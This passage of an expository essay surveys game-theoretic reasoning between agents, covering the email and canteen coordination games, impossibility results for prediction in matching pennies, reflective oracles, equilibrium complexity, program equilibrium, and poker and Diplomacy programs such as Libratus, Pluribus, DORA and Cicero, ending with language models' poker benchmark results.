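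### Players who stop reasoning

Strzalecki applied the same idea to the electronic mail game. If level-0 players always attack, a level-k Ann attacks once her computer has sent more than k/2 messages. She needs two messages at level 2 and six at level 10, the deepest reply that Zhang and Sarkar asked of language models. When ε is 1 percent, two level-2 generals would average payoffs of 0.98 and 0.96 against a weak enemy, whereas two perfect reasoners get 0. But the number of messages required grows with the level, so no fixed number is enough for players at every level.

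In the cognitive hierarchy model, where players expect a mixture of lower levels, a fixed number of messages can be enough for players at every level to attack. With τ = 1.5 again, a level-2 Ann who has sent one message thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Bob is at level 0 and will attack regardless, and a 30 percent chance that he is at level 1 and got her message. The total of 70 percent is just over the two-thirds she needs to attack. At level 3 and above, Ann is less confident and waits for a confirmation. Once she has one, she attacks at every level, and Bob attacks once he has her first message.

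Strzalecki proved that such a number exists if players at high levels put less than about two-thirds of their weight on the levels just below their own. Up to a third of the players can be unlimited reasoners who know how common their type is, and they attack too. Whether a player attacks therefore depends more on how far she expects the other's reasoning to go than on how far her own can.

Rubinstein's failure needs two ingredients: players who reason without limit and expect the same of each other, and information that leaves them about half sure of each other at some level. With common knowledge of the enemy's weakness, unlimited reasoners can attack together. With the same faulty messages, shallower reasoners can as well. It is the combination that makes more rational players do worse. (Programs that read each other's code might not have to rely on messages at all.)

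The weakness of Strzalecki's result is that it depends on how level-0 players behave. Coordination is possible if they attack with a probability above two-thirds. But they are usually assumed to choose at random, in which case level-1 players expect to do better by not attacking, and nobody above level 0 ever attacks.

### What people do

In an experiment that Colin Camerer described in 2003, people played a version of the email game several times with changing partners. According to Strzalecki, very few players refused to attack in the early rounds, and none refused after six or more messages. With repetition, players required more and more messages before attacking, until they required more than the experiment allowed and could no longer coordinate. Strzalecki suggests that they may have revised their view of the others or had more time to analyse the game. Trial and error could also explain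 the change, since a player who attacks alone has a reason to wait for one more message next time. The cap on messages makes the game formally different from Rubinstein's.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, replaced messages with arrival times. Two colleagues reach work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own time. They do best by meeting in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00, so they must go to the office too to be sure of meeting. The same reasoning then applies to someone who arrives at 8:40, and to each earlier time. The only rule that never separates the two is that both always go to the office.

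The 680 people recruited online started with a bonus of $10 and lost some of it in each of up to ten rounds. When they were fully confident, meeting in the canteen cost them a cent, both going to the office cost two cents, and missing each other cost $9.21. If both had always gone to the office, each would have kept $9.80. They kept $2.36 on average, and only 14 percent of the pairs finished ten rounds with any bonus left. A separate group of 122 students played for imaginary money and also lost most of it.

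Across all three groups, about 90 percent chose the canteen at 8:40 and about half did at 8:50, and these shares hardly changed with experience. Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 80 percent of the time, but nearly half of the pairs with someone arriving at 8:50 missed each other. Such a cutoff would do little harm in the email game, because the exchange rarely breaks off after only one or two messages, whereas a third of the possible pairs of arrival times in the canteen game include 8:50.

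When participants were asked afterwards what time would be safe to agree on beforehand, fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that there is none. 89 percent answered that for someone arriving at 8:10, it is common knowledge that both arrived before 9:00, though Bolander and colleagues note that these participants may have had the everyday meaning of the term in mind.

Still, a player who had worked everything out could not have avoided the losses alone. When a player arrived at 8:40, their colleague was equally likely to have arrived at 8:30 or 8:50. People arriving at those times chose the canteen so often that a player who went there would meet their colleague at least 70 percent of the time. A player who followed the office rule would have failed to meet most colleagues.

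## Two reasoners trying to predict each other

The generals and the colleagues in the canteen game wanted the same result, so each would gladly have let the other predict them. In matching pennies, a player who becomes predictable loses. Ann and Bob each turn a penny to heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. If the sides match, Bob pays Ann 1, and if they differ, Ann pays Bob 1. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain equals the other's loss.

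If Ann expects Bob to play heads with probability p, playing heads is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to her, and playing tails is worth 1 − 2p. Unless p is 1/2, one side is better and a rational Ann plays it with certainty, which Bob would exploit if he foresaw it. In the only Nash equilibrium, both therefore choose heads or tails with equal probability, so each can predict only the probabilities of the other's choice.

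No forecasting rule can predict every opponent accurately. Nachbar explains why in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996 draft, published 1997). Whatever rule Ann uses, Bob has a strategy that always plays a move to which her rule gives at most an even chance, so her forecast is off by at least one half in every round. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a machine that works on the same principle and acts against any prediction revealed to it. Bob doesn't need Ann to reveal her forecast if he can calculate it himself.

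### Learning from experience

A learner must therefore start with some beliefs about what the opponent might do. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) gives a condition under which such beliefs are enough. In its model, players repeat a game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a probability for every strategy, random or not, that the others might be following. The players update these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always play a best reply to their current beliefs.

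If each player gives some weight, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using, their predictions become accurate in the long run, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Suppose Ann is 99 percent sure that Bob tosses a coin every round and gives 1 percent to the possibility that he always plays heads. Each head doubles the odds in favour of "always heads", so after ten heads in a row she puts it at 91 percent. If she had started below 1 percent, she would have needed more heads to become that confident.

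The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, or even that the others are rational, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

In some games the condition is easy to meet. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. If Ann is nearly certain that Bob will start defecting in round 20, her best reply may be to start in round 19, which is one of the strategies Bob was already considering.

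### How the grain of truth goes missing

Learning is harder in matching pennies. In Nachbar's example, Ann and Bob each think the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every round, and give each possibility some weight. If the other player did one of these things, they would soon learn which. But none of the three is a best reply to these beliefs, because none uses what a player learns. A best reply for Ann is to guess in round 1 and then keep playing whatever Bob played in round 1. If he always plays that side, she wins every round after the first, and if he is tossing a coin, she does as well as she would with any other strategy. Similarly, Bob can guess in round 1 and then keep playing the opposite of Ann's first move.

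Suppose both play heads in round 1. From round 2 on, Ann plays heads forever, Bob plays tails forever, and Ann loses every time. She has seen one head followed by nothing but tails, which rules out both "always heads" and "always tails", so she becomes certain that Bob is tossing a coin. She therefore expects heads to do as well as tails and has no reason to change.

Adding these cleverer strategies to the list doesn't help, because the best replies to the longer list are cleverer still. Nachbar proved that matching pennies has this problem for any list that meets a few modest conditions. The list must treat the two players alike, include trivial variants of each strategy, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, and include a non-random counterpart for every random strategy.

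The argument starts with any non-random strategy that Bob considers possible for Ann. By the first two conditions, Ann considers it possible that Bob will play the strategy that beats this one in every round. If she could learn to predict Bob's strategy, losing to it forever would not be a best reply. So a player who can learn to predict everything on the list will choose something that isn't on it. In the final article, Nachbar concludes that each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain they would not use.

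This matters for equally capable reasoners because a limit on complexity produces such a list. Suppose Ann believes that Bob's strategy is some program of at most a million lines, and she can learn to predict all such programs. Her best reply then takes more than a million lines. If Bob believes the same about her, both are wrong. Nachbar discusses the principle that I should think my opponent might use any strategy that is optimal for me. He describes it as paradoxical, at least in a strong form, and concludes that some naivety is unavoidable.

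Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on the list. Under this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in a class of games that includes coordination games, such as choosing whether to meet at the station or the park. Nachbar claims only that nobody can rule out failure.

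### Opponents whose tastes are unknown

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reached a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs or how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, the players win treats instead of money. A gets an ice cream cone if both play heads and a milk shake if both play tails, while B wins a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

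Suppose that matching on heads is worth 1.03 to Ann instead of 1. She is then willing to randomise only if she thinks Bob plays heads with probability exactly 2/4.03, or about 49.6 percent. Her forecast depends on the moves so far, and she could have seen only finitely many sequences of moves, so after any number of rounds there are only finitely many forecasts she could hold. Her payoff, however, could have been any real number in some range. The chance that her forecast exactly equals the probability that would make her randomise is therefore zero, so she plays one side for sure, and so does Bob. A good predictor would foresee the other's move and respond to it, but no pair of moves is the best response for both players, so in every round at least one of them must have a badly wrong forecast.

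This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Most of the proof deals with far-sighted players, who might use subtler patterns. Each player can secure about 0 by tossing a coin, and the game is nearly zero-sum, so two accurate predictors can't expect much more than 0 each. If one of them almost always chose one side, the other would predict this and collect nearly 1. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires exact indifference. Foster and Young conclude that if the variation in payoffs is small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any discount factors below 1 and any way of learning from observed moves.

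The proof assumes that a rational player never picks an action that is even slightly worse than another. Players in a quantal response equilibrium randomise without being indifferent, so the theorem doesn't cover them. An outside observer may also predict play better than the players do. In matching pennies, if each player best-responds to the other's past frequencies (fictitious play), the long-run averages approach the equilibrium even though neither player randomises. A forecaster could then predict the averages in a contest between two such systems and still fail to predict the next move.

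### Reflective oracles

Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that studies idealised reasoners, start from the players' programs. If Ann knows Bob's program, she can run it to find out what he will do. If Bob does the same with hers, her program runs his, which runs hers, so neither program finishes.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "Is this program more likely than p to output heads?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

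The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether its own chance of outputting heads is above 50 percent, then output tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output tails, and the answer would be false. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs heads half the time, and at exactly 50 percent either answer is allowed.

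In matching pennies, suppose Ann asks the oracle whether Bob is more likely than not to play heads, then plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Bob asks the same question about Ann and does the opposite. If Ann were more likely to play heads, Bob would always play tails, so Ann would always play tails too, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if she is more likely to play tails. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent only if both players choose heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, so neither player tosses a coin.

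In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device to solve the problem. They considered all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can follow. The best reply to beliefs about these strategies is itself one of them, so each player can choose a best reply and still be using a strategy the others consider possible. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the earlier proof didn't fully cover the case Kalai and Lehrer had posed, and supplied the missing part. In a known repeated game, ordinary Bayesian players with the oracle come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

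They also explain how this fits with the impossibility results. Nachbar required a non-random counterpart for every random strategy, and some strategies that use the oracle have none. Foster and Young let payoffs be any real number, but the programs that describe games and strategies are countable, so they leave out almost all real numbers. The oracle can also produce the exact ties that Foster and Young's proof excludes. Someone who thinks opponents' payoffs vary continuously should still expect prediction to fail.

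No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. At best, the oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. A player approximating the oracle therefore never knows when to stop, unlike someone computing π, who can stop once ten digits are certain.

All players must also consult the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical and hard to justify. In the meeting game, suppose each player goes to the station if the oracle answers that the other is more likely than not to be there. An oracle could consistently send both to the station, both to the park, or each to one of the two at random. If Ann and Bob have different oracles, and hers sends her to the station while his sends him to the park, they miss each other. Sharing an oracle makes the players'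 beliefs agree, which rationality alone doesn't do.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that regard themselves as part of the world they are learning about. Such an agent forecasts its own actions along with everything else. If it thinks another agent resembles it, perhaps because both are copies of one AI model, its choice becomes evidence about what the other will do.

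This changes how it plays the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used for Ann and Bob, suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability r. Cooperating is worth 3r, and defecting is worth 4(1 − r) + r = 4 − 3r, so the agent cooperates if r is above 2/3. In matching pennies, if both players knew they would choose the same side, only the player who wins when the pennies match would benefit.

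These agents also get their grain of truth from reflective oracles, but they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. In it, each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Many decision theorists would say that Ann shouldn't cooperate just because her cooperation is evidence of Bob's, since it doesn't cause his. Meulemans and colleagues think these agents resemble today's AI agents, whose underlying models predict both actions and observations. But the agents in the strongest theorems start with beliefs about every computable universe, which no real system could handle.

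### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Two players who know all the payoffs might skip the learning and calculate an equilibrium. For matching pennies this is easy, and a standard method called linear programming quickly solves any two-player zero-sum game. In general, though, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009). Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that this is true even with two players. (With three or more, the result concerns approximations as close as one likes.)

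PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them. Its defining problem uses a network of 2ⁿ points in which each point has at most one line leading in and one leading out, and a short program computes any point's neighbours. Given one point where a line starts, the task is to find another endpoint, which must exist because the line has to end somewhere. With n = 100, a computer that checked a billion points a second could take 40 trillion years to check them all. PPAD contains every problem that translates efficiently into this one, and a problem is PPAD-complete if this one also translates efficiently into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

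That result still stood in late 2026. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (November 2026) builds on it and adds that exact equilibria with three players belong to a separate complexity class. In the same month, Cheval, Horn and colleagues proved, with the help of an OpenAI model, that another long-open equilibrium problem belongs to PPAD (*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, 2026).

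*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) relies on a theorem by the computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein. The theorem assumes that the network problem takes exponential time. Under that assumption, getting within a certain fixed error of an equilibrium in a two-player game with n actions per player takes roughly n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n.

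According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a similar assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The network problem can be translated into 3-SAT with only a proportional increase in size, so faster methods for 3-SAT also speed up the network problem. The strict assumption, that the network problem's time grows like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above 0, is therefore false if the exponential time hypothesis is. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) uses a looser version, in which the exponent may grow slightly more slowly than n. The looser version is enough for Rubinstein's theorem, and it is not refuted unless the speed-up for 3-SAT is large.

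A fast method for finding equilibria would be a much bigger step. A proof that P = NP would imply that such a method exists, but whether P = NP is still an open question, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) explains. Cryptography gives a separate reason to doubt that a fast method exists. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites work from 2022 which implies that such a method would also give a fast way to solve at least one of two problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

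Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017) reports that Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that when players repeat a game, no way of adapting to earlier rounds efficiently reaches even an approximate equilibrium in every game. These are all worst-case results. Many actual games are easy, and game-playing programs often cope with hard ones by limiting how far they look ahead. But a forecaster who assumes that two AIs will play an equilibrium has to explain why their game is manageable.

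### Programs that read each other

Software has an option that people lack, because a program can show another program its source code. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this case in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, which receives the other's text and then chooses a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Ann and Bob both submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

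The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Defecting was better when the two moves were independent, but here Ann's move depends on which program Bob submits. The programs also avoid the endless regress because they compare texts instead of running each other.

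The method is brittle because a single extra space in Bob's program makes both sides defect, as does any other difference between two equally cooperative programs. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies that move. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, after 20 levels on average if ε is 5 percent. With the same ε, a program that always defects gets an average of only 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 against it.

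Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If Bob's program always defects, Ann can't do better than defect, so each player needs a reason to expect the other to submit a cooperative program. Each player also has to be sure that the text their program reads is the program the other player will run.

Matching pennies stays unpredictable even when the players can read each other's code. Nachbar reports an argument, in the spirit of Ken Binmore's work, in which each player uses a procedure that takes a description of the other's procedure and picks a move. No procedure is a best reply to every other, because for any procedure there is an opposing one that computes which side it favours and plays to beat it. Ann's safest program tosses a coin, and Bob can't do better than break even on average against it, even after reading it.

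## Poker and Diplomacy programs

A player who tosses a coin in matching pennies breaks even on average, however skilled the opponent is. Poker programs have similar protection against any opponent in a vastly larger game, and they have beaten top professionals without modelling how those professionals think. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players need each other's help, the same approach produced a program that did very well among copies of itself but poorly among players modelled on people.

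### Why a poker program can assume a perfect opponent

A tiny version of poker shows where the protection comes from. Ann and Bob each put 1 chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that only she can see. It is equally likely to be high, which wins, or low, which loses. She can check or bet 1 more chip. If she checks, they turn the card over and the winner takes the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his chip, or call by adding 1 more chip before they turn the card over.

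Ann should always bet with a high card. Betting with a low one is a bluff. If she bluffs with probability b, and Bob calls with probability c, her average gain per hand is

(c + 2b − 3bc) / 2.

At b = 1/3, the terms with c cancel, so Ann gains a third of a chip per hand whatever Bob does. If she never bluffed, Bob could hold her to 0 by always folding, and if she always bluffed, he could do it by always calling. Bob can cap her gain at a third of a chip by calling two-thirds of the time, and these two strategies form the equilibrium. (Ann's advantage comes from seeing the card, so it evens out if they swap seats.)

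In any two-player zero-sum game, Ann can calculate as if Bob were perfectly rational, even if she doesn't believe he is. This result goes back to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In equilibrium, Bob's strategy is his best reply to Ann's, and since his gain is her loss, it is also the worst reply for her. If he does anything else, whether out of ignorance, carelessness or some theory about her, she does at least as well, so being wrong about him can't hurt her.

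She may miss out on profit, though. If Bob always calls, she could make half a chip per hand by never bluffing, and if he always folds, she could make a whole chip by always bluffing. But she would have to give up her safe strategy, and Bob could then change his. Some mistakes also benefit an equilibrium player who doesn't notice them. If Ann checks her high cards and Bob calls two-thirds of the time, she averages 0, and he doesn't have to adjust his play.

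Brown and Sandholm (2019) note in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that every superhuman program for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find and exploit opponents' weaknesses.

### Learning from regret

Equilibria are much easier to compute in two-player zero-sum games than in games generally, but two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a computer to visit even once. Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, therefore starts with a simplified game. It treats a $101 bet like a $100 bet and groups similar hands. For the last betting round, this grouping reduces 2.4 billion possible hands to 1.25 million groups.

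Libratus then plays the simplified game against itself, starting at random, and improves through counterfactual regret minimisation. After each practice hand, it works out how much better or worse each alternative action would have done and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. It then favours actions with high regret. In the most common version of the method, the probability of an action is proportional to its regret, and actions with negative regret get no weight.

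Suppose a program that learns this way plays rock against paper and loses 1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won 1, so their regrets are 1 and 2. In the next round it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Its strategy keeps shifting as the regrets change, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. Libratus's average strategy is a rough plan for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint.

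### Searching during a hand

The blueprint is too coarse for the later betting rounds, so when Libratus reaches the third of the four rounds, it calculates a finer strategy for the rest of the hand. Earlier programs calculated such strategies by assuming that the opponent was following the blueprint. That assumption prepares a program for one particular opponent rather than the worst one, so an opponent who switches to another strategy can exploit the program's reply.

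Libratus mostly avoids this by letting its imagined opponent choose, for each hand she might hold, between playing on and taking the amount that hand would have earned against the blueprint. It then searches for a strategy that leaves her no better off than she was against the blueprint, whichever hand she has. Libratus has to estimate those amounts, so the protection is approximate. If the estimates are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy available for that part of the game.

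In small poker games where Brown and Sandholm could measure exploitability exactly, this method reduced it to less than a quarter of what it was without any search. The older method did even better in one game, but in another it made the program nearly ten times as exploitable as no search at all. (Libratus still uses the older method once, on first reaching the third round, because it often works well in practice.)

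In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals typically win about 5 per 100. Each night, Libratus computed replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used often but its blueprint lacked. This was mainly a way to close gaps in its own strategy rather than to exploit theirs.

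### What lies beyond the look-ahead

Libratus searches to the end of the hand, which takes too much computation with six players. Chess programs avoid a similar problem with depth-limited search, looking a limited number of moves ahead and then estimating the value of the position. But a poker position has no fixed value, because its value depends on what the players believe about each other's hidden cards.

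Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Ann chooses first but keeps her choice hidden, and her search stops before Bob's move. If she assumes that Bob will play his equilibrium strategy and choose at random, then rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0, so she may play rock every time. Bob can then win every round by playing paper. The short-sighted players in the centipede game made a similar mistake when they gave the part they couldn't see a single fixed value.

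*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) proposes letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game once the search reaches its depth limit. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent can continue with "always paper", then always playing rock is worth −1, so the search has to find a more balanced strategy. The paper's two-player poker program ran on a four-core processor and beat two earlier top programs.

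Pluribus, the six-player program from 2019, assumes that every player, including itself, can choose among four continuations at the limit of the search: the blueprint, and versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. The four don't cover everything a real opponent might do, but a plan that works against all of them is harder to exploit. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold before it looks up the action for its actual hand, because opponents would learn to fold if it bet only with its best cards.

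With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. Brown and Sandholm illustrate one reason with a game in which players pick spots on a ring and each wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player calculates a different one and takes their place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. Pluribus's learning method also isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players, so Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong humans rather than find an equilibrium.

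Thirteen professionals, each with career winnings above $1 million, played Pluribus in rotating groups of five. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Computing the program's blueprint strategy would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

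This success doesn't show that the approach is safe in other games with many players, because poker gives players few opportunities to help each other and its rules forbid collusion. The copies of Pluribus couldn't collude because each played a fixed strategy and didn't know who its opponents were.

### Seven players with shared interests

Diplomacy players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players write down orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and no player makes much progress without such help. In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn, while in no-press Diplomacy they communicate only through their moves. If a game ends without a winner, a common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum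 of all players' squares. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3 percent each.

In Diplomacy, the players' scores always add up to 100 percent, but any two players can still gain together at the expense of the other five. The minimax argument therefore fails. Bob's best reply is no longer the worst one for Ann, so if he chooses another, he may hurt them both and help a third player.

Allies also face the problem that Ann and Bob had with the station and the park. To take a province together, one has to attack and the other has to support that exact attack. Either ally can be the attacker, but if both attack, the plan fails.

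*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78 percent over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck. But the minimax guarantee applies only to equilibrium strategies, and a program can beat top players without playing one. When the researchers trained another program specifically to beat this version of DORA, it won about 90 percent of their games.

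"No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch" describes DORA, a program trained for the seven-player game and tested against SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. The paper also describes a program that started from human play and then learned by self-play.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
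| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's 11 percent among human-like players is below an equal share, but its results against the other training run are more revealing because human irrationality can't explain them. The two programs learned by the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs settled on different equilibria, although the method isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium with seven players. A forecaster who knew only that all seven players were highly capable would not know which conventions they followed.

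### Planning around human habits

The remedy was to keep the program's plans close to what people do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a planning method called piKL, which starts with a model trained to imitate human moves. Let τᵢ(a) be the probability that the imitation model gives to action a in player i's position, and let πᵢ(a) be the probability in the plan. Each player maximises

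uᵢ(π) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ), where D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σₐ πᵢ(a) · ln[πᵢ(a) / τᵢ(a)].

Here uᵢ(π) is the player's expected payoff when everyone follows the plan. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the plan matches human play exactly and grows as the two differ. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' strategies are held fixed, the best plan is to choose each action with probability proportional to

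τᵢ(a) · e^(uᵢ(a)/λ).

This is the logit rule for noisy choice with an added weight for human habits, except that λ works in the opposite direction, so a larger λ makes payoffs matter less. Suppose people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, but B is worth 5 percentage points more of the final score. A player then chooses B about 15 percent of the time at λ = 0.1 and about 94 percent at λ = 0.01. The other players' strategies aren't fixed, so the program repeatedly adjusts everyone's probabilities until each player's probabilities follow the rule, given what the others do.

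Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used this in both the training and play of a program called Diplodocus. When Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves, it draws λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so the predicted players differ in how rational they are, with some following human habits and others pursuing payoffs. After the opening turn, it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, which makes them close to a best reply to that mixture.

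In a 200-game tournament of no-press Diplomacy, 62 people played in groups of six with one program at each table. They knew that one player was a program but not which one.

| Program | What it expects of the other players | Average score | Rank of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human habits, adjusted for payoffs | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with smaller penalties in training | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
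| BRBot | Exactly what the imitation model predicts | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | The strategies it learned by self-play | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks adjust for the strength of the opposition and the starting country, and include only participants who played at least five games. Imitation models blunder more often than people do, so a program designed to respond to one, as BRBot is, expects more mistakes than people make. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. In games against other programs, however, both versions of Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 percent, while BRBot scored 18 percent.

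Those games also suggest that starting from human play isn't enough. A program that began with an imitation model but trained without the penalty scored only 15 percent.

### Adding negotiation

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero about a month later. Cicero played the full game, including negotiation. It used piKL to predict the other players' moves from the board and its conversations with them. It then chose its own move and the move it wanted from its partner, and a language model turned this plan into a message. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically harmful.

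Cicero predicted a player's moves from what people usually do after a similar conversation and from whether the player would gain by doing something else. It had no separate test for lies. In one example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85 percent and pulled back. When England instead answered with hostility, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90 percent and kept its armies in place.

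Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, more than double its opponents' 12.4 percent, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. Its foresight was limited because it considered how a message would affect moves in the current turn, but not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most of its games but found that it hadn't mastered communication and persuasion.

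### How language models play

All of these programs were built for one game. General-purpose language models now play the same games without special training, often against each other. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle added two-player poker to Game Arena, a public platform where models compete. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that chess players can see the whole game, whereas poker tests how models handle uncertainty and adapt to an opponent's style. OpenAI's o3 won an earlier five-day tournament between nine models, but TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that the models struggled with bluffing and basic maths. Tournaments like this rank models only against each other, so the winner may still play poorly.

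Provost and colleagues therefore used a fixed, very strong opponent. GTO Wizard AI approximates an equilibrium, and it had beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Each language model played 5,000 hands against it without tools. The results, corrected for luck, include some very simple strategies for comparison:

| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
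|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Folding whenever possible | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Random actions | −284.9 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. In less than three years, OpenAI's models improved from that result to a loss of 16 big blinds per 100 hands, and companies have released stronger models since the test. The best result is close to the 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands that the four professionals lost to Libratus, but the opponents were different programs, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.3 plays as well as those professionals did.

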